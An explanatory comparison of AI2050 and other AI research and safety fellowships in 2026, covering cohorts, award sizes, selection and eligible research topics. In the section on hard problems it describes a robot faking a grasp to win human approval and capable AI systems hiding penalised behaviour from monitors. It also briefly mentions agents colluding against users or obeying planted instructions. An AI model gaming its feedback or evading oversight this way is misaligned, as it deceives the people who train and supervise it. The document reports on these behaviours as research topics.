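# Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowships compared with other AI safety and AI research fellowships

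## The fellowships and where each stands in December 2026

AI2050 is a fellowship programme of Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. It pays professors, postdoctoral researchers and a few people outside universities to work on problems its founders think must be solved for artificial intelligence to benefit society. It has named 127 fellows since 2022.

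Several other funders also support individual researchers who study AI and its risks. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, chose its first class of doctoral students in 2018. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) supported its first doctoral fellows in 2025, and some AI companies run their own fellowships. The programmes differ in whom they support, what they hope to get from the research and, by the end of 2026, whether they are open to new applicants.

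A research fellowship is an award to a named person, for a fixed period, to do research. For a doctoral student, it usually covers tuition and living costs. Professors already have salaries, so their fellowships tend to pay for assistants, equipment, computing and time. The usual alternative is a project grant, where reviewers judge a proposed piece of work and the funder expects the money to be spent on it. A fellowship funder judges mainly the person and leaves them more choice of problem. This is appealing in a young field, where nobody can say with much confidence which lines of work will matter in five years. Students with their own funding also depend less on their supervisor's grants, so they are less tied to the supervisor's topics. But the funder has less control, and a fellow may drift towards work that the funder would never have paid for directly.

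In practice the two forms overlap. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a "broad mandate" to decide for themselves which research was most valuable, which is close to funding a person outright. AI2050 also selects people, but it gives each fellow the award for a particular project related to the programme's list of hard problems.

### AI2050

Schmidt Futures, an earlier philanthropic venture of the Schmidts, launched AI2050 in February 2022 and announced that the couple would commit $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt conceived the programme with James Manyika, a technologist who had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. The idea grew partly out of *The Age of AI*, a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher, and partly out of an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Manyika was editing. Schmidt and Manyika still co-chair the programme (Moore and Halpern,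 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*), which now belongs to Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit the Schmidts founded in 2024.

AI2050's founders explain its purpose by asking researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and then to identify which problems people solved and which opportunities they took to bring that about. Preventing harm is therefore one part of the answer among others. The first five Senior Fellows show how broad the founders meant the program to be. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose project aimed at AI with provable safety, as well as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal philosopher John Tasioulas.

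AI2050 has two grades of fellow. Senior Fellows are established leaders in their fields, and Early Career Fellows are mostly postdoctoral researchers and professors who do not yet have tenure. The counts below come from Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* for the first four years and from Kohlhaas's *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (2026) for 2026.

| Year | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows | Total |
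|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| All years | 30 | 97 | 127 |

Schmidt Sciences generally reserves five senior and fifteen early career awards a year, and says it gives more in response to an extraordinary pool of candidates. Every early career cohort after the first has had more than fifteen fellows.

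The announcements allow a rough estimate of how much of the $125 million these fellows account for. The first early career cohort could receive up to $4 million, according to Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The ceiling for the 25 fellows of 2024 was $12 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Schmidt Sciences put the 2025 cohort at more than $18 million, and Kohlhaas reports up to $16 million for the 2026 cohort. Together these come to about $50 million. They leave out the first five Senior Fellows and the whole of the 2023 cohort, 31 people, who would add some $20 million if they cost as much per head as the fellows of 2025. The resulting total of about $70 million is well short of the $125 million that the Schmidts pledged, but it covers only the awards. Fellows may also receive extra money for collaborations and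 computing, and the programme holds an annual gathering.

The five-year AI2050 pledge made in February 2022 ends early in 2027. The newest awards run for three years, into 2029, so current fellows have support beyond that date. Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced a second commitment or a last cohort, so it is unclear whether there will be a class of 2027.

Researchers cannot apply for an AI2050 fellowship. The program selects fellows by closed nomination, considering only people put forward by nominators the funder has chosen. Its status is therefore better described as "active" than "open".

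### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's programme was for people at an earlier stage, current and incoming doctoral students in AI and machine learning. The funder wanted students who would make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. It thought AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, most likely for the better but with significant risks. It planned one or two gatherings of fellows a year and said it wanted to build a community as much as to support a few promising researchers (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018).

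The first class had seven members. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) introduced a class of eight more students, and Open Philanthropy chose ten in 2020. The 2021 class almost certainly had five. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) mentions four researchers and $1 million but includes five names and biographies. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a notice of the same grant from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, lists five researchers and $1.3 million. With the eleven students chosen in 2022, the total comes to 41, at an estimated cost of about $9 million.

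The class of 2022 was the last, and Open Philanthropy's grants database lists no later one. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021) invited applications for that class in October 2021. It gave no indication that the programme was near its end, and it mentioned possible renewal for students who needed more than five years. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced the end or explained it, so any account of its reasons would be a guess.

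There is also no obvious replacement. By mid-2025 Open Philanthropy was taking applications from individuals and organisations under *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The call was meant mainly to help fields such as technical alignment research, AI governance and information security grow, rather than to pay for direct work in them. A doctoral student's own research is direct work, so the call might have helped some students a little without doing what the fellowship did.

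The end of this programme may affect AI2050, because the two have funded some of the same people at different stages of their careers. Aditi Raghunathan was in Open Philanthropy's first class, in 2018, and later in the first group of AI2050 Early Career Fellows. Chris Maddison, also in the 2018 class, joined AI2050 in 2026. Dan Hendrycks, from the class of 2020, joined in 2023. Adam Gleave and Maksym Andriushchenko, both from the class of 2022, joined in 2025 and 2026. Strong students often win several awards, and these five are a small share of the 97 Early Career Fellows, so the overlap doesn't prove that the earlier fellowship made the later one possible. It does illustrate how AI2050 supports researchers whose doctoral years someone else has paid for.

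### The Buterin fellowships

FLI's fellowships have a much narrower purpose. They fund research on AI existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two main strands support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the doctoral strand is for students who plan to do such research, or who are already in a doctoral programme and would otherwise have no funding for it. FLI also says that it wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, which is why it places an unusual condition on fellows' later employment. It runs the fellowships with another nonprofit, the Beneficial AI Foundation.

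FLI lists fifteen doctoral fellows, with eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. The doctoral classes had thus shrunk well before FLI suspended the programme.

Five of the first eight were also Open Phil AI Fellows, and the two funders split the cost of supporting them equally, as Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) explains. Open Philanthropy called the five "Postdoctoral Fellows" of FLI, which looks like a slip, since all of them were doctoral students and are on FLI's doctoral list. Because of this overlap, the two programmes, with 41 and 15 fellows, have 51 different fellows in total.

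The most recent deadlines were 21 November 2025 for doctoral applicants and 5 January 2026 for postdoctoral applicants. In August 2026 FLI's list of doctoral fellows still ended with the class of 2025. By then FLI had announced that it would accept no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reassessed the programme's direction. According to Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the pause covers all FLI's fellowships, including a smaller one for doctoral students who work on AI governance between the United States and China. FLI has given no date for a decision and advises prospective applicants to plan accordingly. It has not said that the programme is over, and it praises what past fellows have achieved, but a funder that was only adjusting the terms would probably have given a timetable.

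### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

CAIF's fellowship is the youngest of the nonprofit programmes and the only one that doctoral students can apply to in December 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and of what goes wrong when many of them interact. For example, two systems might learn to collude in ways their owners cannot see. The fellowship aims to bring doctoral students into this field and keep them in touch with others working in it.

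The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship's first cohort began in 2025. For 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation chose fourteen fellows from 240 applications. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 35% more applications than the year before, which implies about 178 in the first round. The next call, the foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, closes on 20 December 2026 and is open to current doctoral students and people who have not yet started a doctorate.

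The Open Philanthropy and FLI programmes, which have stopped, paid a student's tuition and living costs. CAIF gives most of its fellows budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and reserves help with living expenses for a few top-ranked applicants. A student generally needs another source of income first, so the CAIF fellowship is not a straightforward substitute for the other two.

### Company fellowships

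Technology companies use the word "fellowship" for two different arrangements. One is the company PhD fellowship, an award to a doctoral student who stays at a university while working on a thesis. Google, NVIDIA and Amazon have all made such awards. They cover many areas of computing, and students don't need an interest in safety to win one. In that respect they are more like ordinary academic scholarships than like FLI's programme.

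A company safety fellowship is closer to a research placement, in which an AI developer pays someone from outside to do safety research under its mentors for some months. Fellows need not be students. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took its first group in 2025. OpenAI followed in 2026 with a pilot for outside researchers, engineers and other specialists. Its subjects include alignment, robustness, privacy and preventing misuse. The pilot was due to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI launches Safety Fellowship pilot*, which would put it a little past its midpoint in early December.

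The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* sets the pilot against the history of OpenAI's own safety teams. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team that October. In February 2026 it disbanded Superalignment's successor, the Mission Alignment team, after sixteen months. The dates alone do not show that OpenAI intended the pilot to replace permanent safety staff, though they raise the suspicion that it is moving safety work outside the company. A pilot of less than five months would be a poor replacement for those staff.

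The position of the nonprofit programmes and of OpenAI's pilot in December 2026 is as follows.

| Programme | Founding year | Career stage | Latest cohort | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 | 2022 | Professors, postdoctoral researchers and a few others | 2026: 6 senior, 22 early career | Active, by closed nomination; five-year commitment ends in early 2027 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2018 (first class) | Doctoral students | 2022: 11 fellows | Ended; no class since 2022 |
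| Buterin fellowships | 2021 | Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers | 2025: 2 doctoral fellows | Paused; no date for reopening |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2025 (first cohort) | Current and prospective doctoral students | 2026: 14 fellows | Open until 20 December 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 2026 | Outside researchers, engineers and other specialists | Pilot, from September 2026 | Pilot due to end on 5 February 2027 |

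## Who is chosen and how much they receive

Schmidt Sciences considers only people its nominators suggest for AI2050, while Open Philanthropy, FLI and CAIF have let any student at the right stage apply for their doctoral fellowships. The awards also differ greatly in size, mostly because professors and students need money for different things.

### How AI2050 chooses

For both its senior and early career awards, Schmidt Sciences favours ambitious, interdisciplinary work that ordinary funders tend to turn down. Each award supports a particular project, so nominees presumably have to describe one before the final choice.

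Early Career Fellows are usually assistant professors. Of the fifteen in the first cohort (Schmidt Futures, 2022), eleven were assistant professors, three were postdoctoral researchers who have since taken faculty posts, and one was a scientist at Fermilab, a US national laboratory. The programme makes exceptions for people outside academic careers. Dan Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave was running FAR.AI, both nonprofit research organisations, when they became fellows.

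Closed nomination spares hundreds of people from writing applications that would fail, and spares the funder from reading them. It can also bring in people who would never have applied. A well-funded professor has little reason to enter an open competition, and someone in another discipline may not think an AI fellowship is meant for them. The 2023 Senior Fellows included Stephanie Dinkins, a professor of art, and Kelly Chibale, who works on drug discovery in Cape Town. An open call on computer science mailing lists might not have reached either of them.

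Nominators can only suggest people they know or know of, and researchers can't put themselves forward. The process can therefore miss a strong researcher who works at a little-known university or has recently changed fields. The announcements don't name the nominators or give the number of nominees, so outsiders can't judge how often this happens or calculate AI2050's selection rate.

The fellows' employers offer some indirect evidence about who is chosen. At the end of 2024 the programme had 71 fellows at 37 institutions in seven countries, according to Schmidt Sciences. *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (Manning, 2025) reports 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries a year later. The programme therefore added 28 fellows but a net total of only five institutions. MIT employs 12 of the 99 fellows, more than any other institution.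 In 2026 MIT gained another five fellows and Carnegie Mellon, according to Kohlhaas, gained three, so the two universities received eight of that year's 28 awards.

The programme reaches beyond North America and Europe. It chose a researcher at an Indian institution every year from 2023 to 2025, and it has fellows in Singapore and South Africa. But up to 2025 it had nobody at an institution in China or Latin America.

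### Open applications

Open Philanthropy ran its last call as an open competition. It posted the call to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list on 15 October 2021, with applications due two weeks later and letters of recommendation a week after that. It especially encouraged women and members of minorities to apply. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI.

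FLI's doctoral competition, like Open Philanthropy's, was open to people who had not yet started a doctorate. FLI reimbursed shortlisted applicants for the fees of applying to up to five doctoral programmes. According to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*, postdoctoral applicants first had to find a host mentor, typically a professor, who would commit in writing to supporting their research on existential safety. FLI set no geographical limits on applicants or hosts. The mentor requirement is a little like closed nomination, because applicants can't compete unless a professor vouches for them.

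A few open programmes have published enough to work out a selection rate. One is a Microsoft-funded fellowship in trustworthy AI for early-career computing researchers, run by the Computing Research Association. The Buffalo News reports that it had more than 300 applicants for eight places.

| Programme and year | Applicants | Fellows | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | Under 4% |
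| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2021 | More than 397 | 5 | Under 1.3% |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |
| Trustworthy AI fellowship (Microsoft), 2026–27 | More than 300 | 8 | Under 2.7% |

Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate fell so far because applications more than doubled in three years while the class shrank. The difference in rates doesn't necessarily mean that Cooperative AI fellows faced weaker competition than Open Philanthropy fellows. CAIF recruits from a smaller field, and its applicants may be better matched to what it is looking for. A fellowship that promises up to five years of full funding will also attract many people with only a slight chance.

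The doctoral programmes give little evidence that open applications spread awards across more universities than closed nomination does. Open Philanthropy's 2022 class had eleven students at five universities, and four of the students were at Berkeley. Six of the fifteen doctoral fellows listed by the Future of Life Institute were also at Berkeley, a much higher share than MIT has in AI2050. The concentration in AI2050 may therefore have as much to do with where researchers work as with how Schmidt Sciences finds them, though these numbers are small and students interested in AI safety tend to go where professors already work on it. An open call does allow people to be considered without knowing a nominator.

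The successful students already had research experience. In Open Philanthropy's first class, Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI system to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison had been a founding member of the project that produced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Both had won a best-paper award at a leading machine learning conference.

The safety fellowships run by companies have the loosest formal requirements. Anthropic, for example, does not require a doctorate. An experienced programmer who wants to move into safety research could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, but would have to enroll at a university to be eligible for any of the doctoral awards.

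### What AI2050 pays

Schmidt Sciences usually announces the maximum total funding for a cohort and leaves universities to report what individual fellows receive.

| Cohort | Fellows | Maximum for the group | Length | Individual awards reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, early career | 15 | $4 million | 2 years | Early career: up to $300,000 |
| 2023, senior | 7 | $7 million | Not announced | None |
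| 2023, early career | 19 | $5.5 million | 2 years | Early career: up to $300,000 |
| 2024, both grades | 25 | $12 million | 2 years | Senior: $1 million |
| 2025, both grades | 28 | More than $18 million | 3 years | Early career: $500,000 |
| 2026, both grades | 28 | $16 million | 3 years | Senior: $1 million |

The maximum for early career fellows in 2023 comes from Schmidt Sciences (2024), and the one for that year's Senior Fellows from Schmidt Futures.

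The standard senior award seems to be $1 million. In 2023, seven Senior Fellows received a total of $7 million, an average of $1 million each. Cornell University's *Carla Gomes named Schmidt AI2050 Senior Fellow* (2024) reports $1 million over two years for a computer scientist in the 2024 cohort. For 2026, UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* reports $1 million over three years for a philosopher who studies how AI may change human values.

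Schmidt Sciences announced only a combined total for some cohorts, so the early career awards in those years have to be estimated. If all six Senior Fellows of 2026 receive $1 million each, $10 million of the $16 million total remains for the 22 Early Career Fellows, or about $455,000 each if shared equally. The same calculation gives $350,000 each for 2024 and about $524,000 for 2025.

Northeastern University's *Shi Named AI2050 Early Career Fellow* reports a $500,000 grant to Weiyan Shi, who studies how AI systems persuade people. That is within 5% of the 2025 estimate, so the method seems sound. The grant also suggests that early career awards became smaller in 2026, because paying 22 people $500,000 and six people $1 million would cost $17 million, which is $1 million more than the maximum. Schmidt Sciences may have lowered the standard early career award or may be giving some fellows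 less than others.

The totals are misleading because awards went from two years to three. The maximum was about $6 million a year for both the 2024 and 2025 cohorts, although the 2025 total appears 50% larger. The 2025 cohort also had three more people. The 2026 maximum is about $5.3 million a year. Senior Fellows have lost the most from the longer term, since their $1 million now comes to about $333,000 a year instead of $500,000. Early career awards have grown roughly in line with their length, so they have stayed between about $150,000 and $175,000 a year since 2022.

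### What students and company fellows receive

Open Philanthropy and FLI chose almost the same terms for doctoral students. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. FLI pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. It also provides a $10,000 research fund, which it does not describe as annual. If the fund is a single payment, a Buterin fellow receives one-fifth of what an Open Philanthropy fellow received for research expenses over five years.

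Five years of support on Open Philanthropy's terms would cost $250,000 before tuition, but the average fellow cost less. The first class cost about $178,000 per student. The equivalent figure for the 2022 class, in which FLI paid half the cost of five students, is about $216,000. Many fellows were already partway through their doctorates and needed fewer than five years of support. Gleave, for example, was in his fifth year when he won the award.

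CAIF's terms were similar at first but have become less generous. For its 2025 cohort, it offered up to $40,000 plus tuition. For 2026, it reserved the $40,000 for its top candidates, and under the 2027 call most fellows will get no help with living costs. Dropping full funding allows a small foundation to support more students.

Anthropic pays its fellows closer to professional rates. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week for four months, or roughly $67,000 in total. It also offered about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 in total. One month's computing budget is larger than FLI's entire research fund for a doctoral student.

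### The awards compared by year

Converting each award to a yearly rate makes the differences easier to see.

| Fellow | Length of award | Rate per year | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 Senior Fellow, 2026 | 3 years | About $333,000 | A research project, including assistants and equipment |
| AI2050 Early Career Fellow, 2026 | 3 years | About $152,000 (estimated) | A research project, including assistants and equipment |
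| Buterin doctoral fellow | 5 years | $40,000, plus tuition and a research fund | Living costs and tuition |
| Anthropic fellow, 2026 | 4 months | About $200,000 in stipend and $180,000 in computing | Living costs and experiments |

An Anthropic fellowship provides about $127,000 over four months, roughly an eighth of a senior AI2050 award. Its yearly rate is higher than a Senior Fellow's, but fellows receive the full yearly amount only if Anthropic extends the placement.

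The larger difficulty in comparing these sums is that they pay for different things. A Senior Fellow, who already has a salary, could use $333,000 a year to support six doctoral students at Open Philanthropy's rate of $50,000, and an Early Career Fellow could support three. Both would have to find tuition elsewhere and would have little or nothing left for experiments. A senior award is therefore closer to the budget of a small research group than to a personal income, whereas a Buterin fellow is a student who lives on the $40,000.

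A funder with $1 million can back one experienced researcher and let that person decide whom to hire, or support four students for most of a doctorate and let them choose their own problems. The experienced researcher can start a large project at once and has a record the funder can judge. Funding the students is riskier, but they are more likely to take up questions that no professor is working on yet.

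### Support beyond the money

Most of the programmes also try to help their fellows make contacts. Schmidt Sciences introduces Early Career Fellows to people outside their field who might use or publicise their results. This could matter a lot to a climate modeller, for example, who needs a government agency to adopt a new method. FLI invites its fellows to online and in-person events with other researchers in existential safety.

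Open Philanthropy seems to have particularly valued this side of its programme. In its 2021 call, it invited students who already had funding to apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them, which suggests that it cared about more than paying for research.

Company safety fellows get regular supervision from staff at an AI developer, which none of the nonprofit programmes offers as standard. This may be worth more than the stipend to someone new to the field, though an established professor needs it much less.

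### From a doctoral fellowship to AI2050

Five researchers are known to have received both an Open Phil AI Fellowship and an AI2050 award, with the AI2050 award coming three to eight years later. The gap was three years for Gleave and Hendrycks and four for Aditi Raghunathan and Maksym Andriushchenko. In that time, Raghunathan went from being a second-year student at Stanford to an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. Andriushchenko was a doctoral student in Lausanne when he won the first award and was running his own research group in Tübingen by the second, according to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers.

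Maddison took the longest, and his work had moved furthest from the concerns of his first funder, Open Philanthropy. It had chosen him partly for his interest in the long-term effects of AI, but its doctoral fellowship had little influence on what he studied eight years later. His AI2050 project is about finding new medicines when reliable data are scarce, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*.

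No Buterin doctoral fellow was among AI2050's fellows up to 2025. The first Buterin class dates only from 2022, so most of its members have had little time to reach the career stage at which AI2050 selects fellows. One of them, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at Toronto, and AI2050 chooses mostly assistant professors as its Early Career Fellows.

The programmes also overlap within research groups. Six of the 18 students in Open Philanthropy's first and last classes had an adviser who became an AI2050 Senior Fellow. Percy Liang advised Raghunathan and Qian Huang, and Stuart Russell advised Cassidy Laidlaw. Liang and Russell were already Senior Fellows when Huang and Laidlaw won their awards in the 2022 class, so AI2050 was funding the professors' projects while Open Philanthropy funded the students.

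These connections may help some students. The people whom Schmidt Sciences would ask for nominations are likely to know a Senior Fellow's former students. Raghunathan and Liang both joined AI2050 in 2022, though her research record could easily explain her selection without his help.

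## What research qualifies and how each programme treats catastrophic risk

According to Schmidt Sciences, an AI2050 award supports work on one or more of ten hard problems. Only a few of these concern catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale. FLI funds only research that could help prevent an existential catastrophe. The remaining programmes focus on catastrophic risk more than AI2050 does but less exclusively than FLI, and a project that suits one programme may have no chance at another.

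### The ten hard problems

James Manyika, AI2050's co-chair, compiled the *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* from earlier research and from conversations with people who develop AI or study its effects. The list sorts the problems into four groups, shown here in shortened form.

| Group | Hard problem | Some of the examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI | Causal reasoning, new scientific theories, more efficient computing |
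| Capabilities | 2. Make AI safe, secure and reliable enough to keep public trust | Bias, factual errors, privacy, explainability |
| Capabilities | 3. Control increasingly capable AI and align it with people | Wrongly specified goals, self-improving systems, catastrophic risks |
| Impact | 4. Use AI on humanity's greatest challenges | Health, climate, mathematics, space exploration |
| Impact | 5. Handle the economic effects of AI | The future of work, competition between firms |
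| Impact | 6. Widen access to AI and participation in building it | Research resources, diversity of disciplines |
| Responsibility | 7. Develop and deploy AI responsibly in different settings | Publication, open-source releases |
| Responsibility | 8. Manage misuse, competition and coordination between countries and companies | Autonomous weapons, development races, verifiable treaties |
| Co-evolution | 9. Adapt governments and other institutions to AI | Regulation, education |
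| Co-evolution | 10. Work out what it means to be human in the age of AI | Meaning and purpose, life without economic striving |

Manyika defines "solving" a problem loosely, to include progress that keeps people well ahead of it as AI changes. That makes sense for security, where attackers adapt to every defence, but it leaves no clear point at which a problem counts as solved.

The first group, "capabilities", is the oddest because it could include both a researcher trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one trying to stop it from escaping human control. Problem 1 is about making AI more powerful, up to and including AGI, which roughly means AI able to do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. Problem 3 is about keeping such systems under control. Manyika asks for AI that is safe as well as more capable in his description of the group, so the combination is deliberate.

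Only problem 3 names catastrophic risks, as one of about ten examples. Problem 8 covers some political causes of catastrophe, including races in which developers sacrifice safety for speed, as well as how to govern the arrival of AGI.

Manyika said he would revise the list as AI progressed, but it was last updated in June 2023. The 2026 fellows are still working from that version.

### Incompetent systems and competent ones

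The titles of problems 2 and 3 both mention safety, but *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by the system's competence. Problem 2 concerns harm from systems that fail at their task, while problem 3 concerns systems that are good at pursuing a goal that people do not want.

A system of the first kind might receive data unlike anything in its training and give a confident wrong answer. The danger is constant because developers train systems on past data, which may not match the data the systems receive in use. Remedies include testing a system with deliberately difficult inputs and training it to recognise unfamiliar data and fail safely.

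As an example of the second kind, Leech and colleagues cite a 2017 OpenAI robot that was trained to grasp a ball using feedback from people watching through a fixed camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. The training rewarded people's approval, so making the robot more reliable would only have made it fake the grasp more consistently.

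The same problem becomes more serious as systems get better at planning. A capable system might learn to recognise when people are monitoring it and hide behaviour they would penalise. Harsher penalties could then make the problem worse, because training would favour the systems that hide best. Leech and colleagues call this possibly the greatest risk of its type and say that researchers have already seen rudimentary examples.

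This distinction matters when comparing fellowships, because work on problem 3 is much closer to FLI's subject than most work on problem 2. But the boundary is blurred, as Leech and colleagues also describe alignment as a kind of robustness, in which a system must keep the right goals in new situations. A researcher who can describe the same project either way has some freedom to choose the description that suits the funder.

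Leech and colleagues are less enthusiastic about problem 1. They argue that an entire industry already works on it, so additional effort may achieve less there than on the other problems. More capable AI also leaves society less time to prepare. They put problem 4 in the same category and call the two "the accelerator pedal".

The review covers research published up to January 2023 and quotes a version of problem 1 that does not mention AGI. If that quotation is complete, Manyika added AGI to the problem's goals in a later revision. Problem 3 already referred to AGI as something people would eventually need to control.

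### What the other programmes fund

The Future of Life Institute includes its definition of AI existential safety research in the eligibility rules for its doctoral fellowship. The definition covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research could make that less likely. It also covers technical research that could, if successful, help humanity reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to extremely low levels.

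The words "if it succeeded" allow speculative research. A student can propose a theory with a small chance of working if its success would matter for human survival. A project to make chatbots less biased would not meet this standard, even if it were almost certain to work.

FLI also excludes work that reduces harms short of existential ones, or that makes AI systems more generally competent, unless it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. A student who wanted to build a better planning agent, for instance, would have to explain how the agent would help researchers understand or prevent dangerous behaviour. Read literally, these rules exclude most of problems 1, 2 and 4 to 7 on Manyika's list.

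Open Philanthropy put more weight on the student and less on the project than FLI does. Under its broad mandate, fellows decided how to act on their concern for AI's long-term effects. Open Philanthropy could therefore support a student whose work had no obvious connection to catastrophe, which is difficult under FLI's definition.

CAIF selects research based on whether it concerns cooperation involving AI systems, rather than on the size of the harm at stake. It also asks applicants how their research might cause harm. This question is especially useful for cooperative AI, because a method that helps AI systems rely on each other's commitments could also help them collude against their users.

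Company safety fellowships focus on problems that AI developers encounter in their own models. Most of the subjects in OpenAI's pilot, including robustness, privacy and misuse, belong to problem 2, and only alignment clearly belongs to problem 3. An applicant could work on any of these subjects without believing that AI could cause extinction.

Company PhD fellowships accept an even broader range of research. In 2026, three doctoral students at ISTA, a research institute in Austria, won Google PhD Fellowships for work on AI. Safety researchers can win them too. Maksym Andriushchenko held both a Google PhD fellowship and an Open Phil AI Fellowship, according to Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. The two funders supported him for different reasons, and neither required him to change his subject.

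### Five AI2050 projects against the other criteria

Five of the projects that AI2050 chose in 2026 show how much the programmes' criteria differ in practice. The verdicts below are interpretations of what each programme has published, and the funders might disagree with them. They are based only on the subject of the research, not on career stage, because the fellows are too senior for a doctoral award.

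| Project | Closest hard problem | FLI | Open Philanthropy | CAIF | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison: finding medicines when data are scarce | 4 | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| Perdomo: allocating scarce public services | 7 | No | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Danks: how AI could change human values | 10 | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Abdelnabi: trust between AI agents | 3 | Possible | Likely | Yes | Yes |
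| Andriushchenko: measuring AI's capabilities and risks | 3 | Likely | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |

Chris Maddison's project is the clearest case. He will develop methods that learn from many different kinds of scientific measurement to make up for the shortage of data, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science. The work could save lives, but it has no evident bearing on existential risk or on cooperation between AI systems, and OpenAI's safety topics don't cover it. Open Philanthropy might have let a fellow it had already chosen pursue the project, but an applicant who proposed it would have had trouble showing that the long-term effects of AI were central to the work.

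Juan Carlos Perdomo studies how public institutions use AI to decide which patients see a doctor, which pupils get extra tutoring or which unemployed people receive training. Schmidt Sciences' *Juan Carlos Perdomo* describes a plan to make such decisions efficient and fair and to test the methods with government agencies. A bad allocation system can harm many people, but people can correct or replace it. The project therefore addresses a non-existential harm, a category that FLI leaves out.

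David Danks's work on human values is a harder case. In their discussion of governance, Leech and colleagues list the gradual erosion of values through competition as one of four sources of extreme risk, alongside nuclear war, lasting totalitarian rule and misaligned AI. If Danks's work showed how AI might permanently damage human values, it could meet FLI's definition. A study of how chatbots affect people's opinions probably would not. Open Philanthropy's interest in long-term effects fits the question, but its fellowship was for students of AI and machine learning, and Danks is a philosopher.

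Sahar Abdelnabi studies what happens when AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, trust one another too much. An agent might share private data because another asked for it, or follow instructions that an attacker had planted. ELLIS reports that she will combine safeguards in the design of such systems with policy controls and agents that learn to reason about whom to trust. Her work fits CAIF's field very closely, and its security and privacy questions would also fit OpenAI's programme. FLI would probably want to know how well the defences would hold up against much more capable systems.

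There is some evidence that Andriushchenko's project would satisfy the most demanding funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given $1 million for his safety research, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*. Whether the project would qualify with FLI would depend on which risks he measures. Better tests of whether a model can deceive its overseers would clearly qualify, but a general benchmark of ability might count as competence research unless it served a wider plan.

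AI2050 funds all five. FLI would probably accept Andriushchenko. Abdelnabi or Danks might persuade it, but each would have to argue for a link to existential risk, which AI2050 does not require.

### How much of AI2050 is about safety

Schmidt Sciences' labels are too broad to give an exact count of the 2026 cohort by hard problem. Perdomo's page, for example, lists his hard problem as "Responsibility", a group that includes both fair public services and treaties on AI weapons. The "Capabilities" label would be even less informative, because it covers both building more powerful AI and controlling it.

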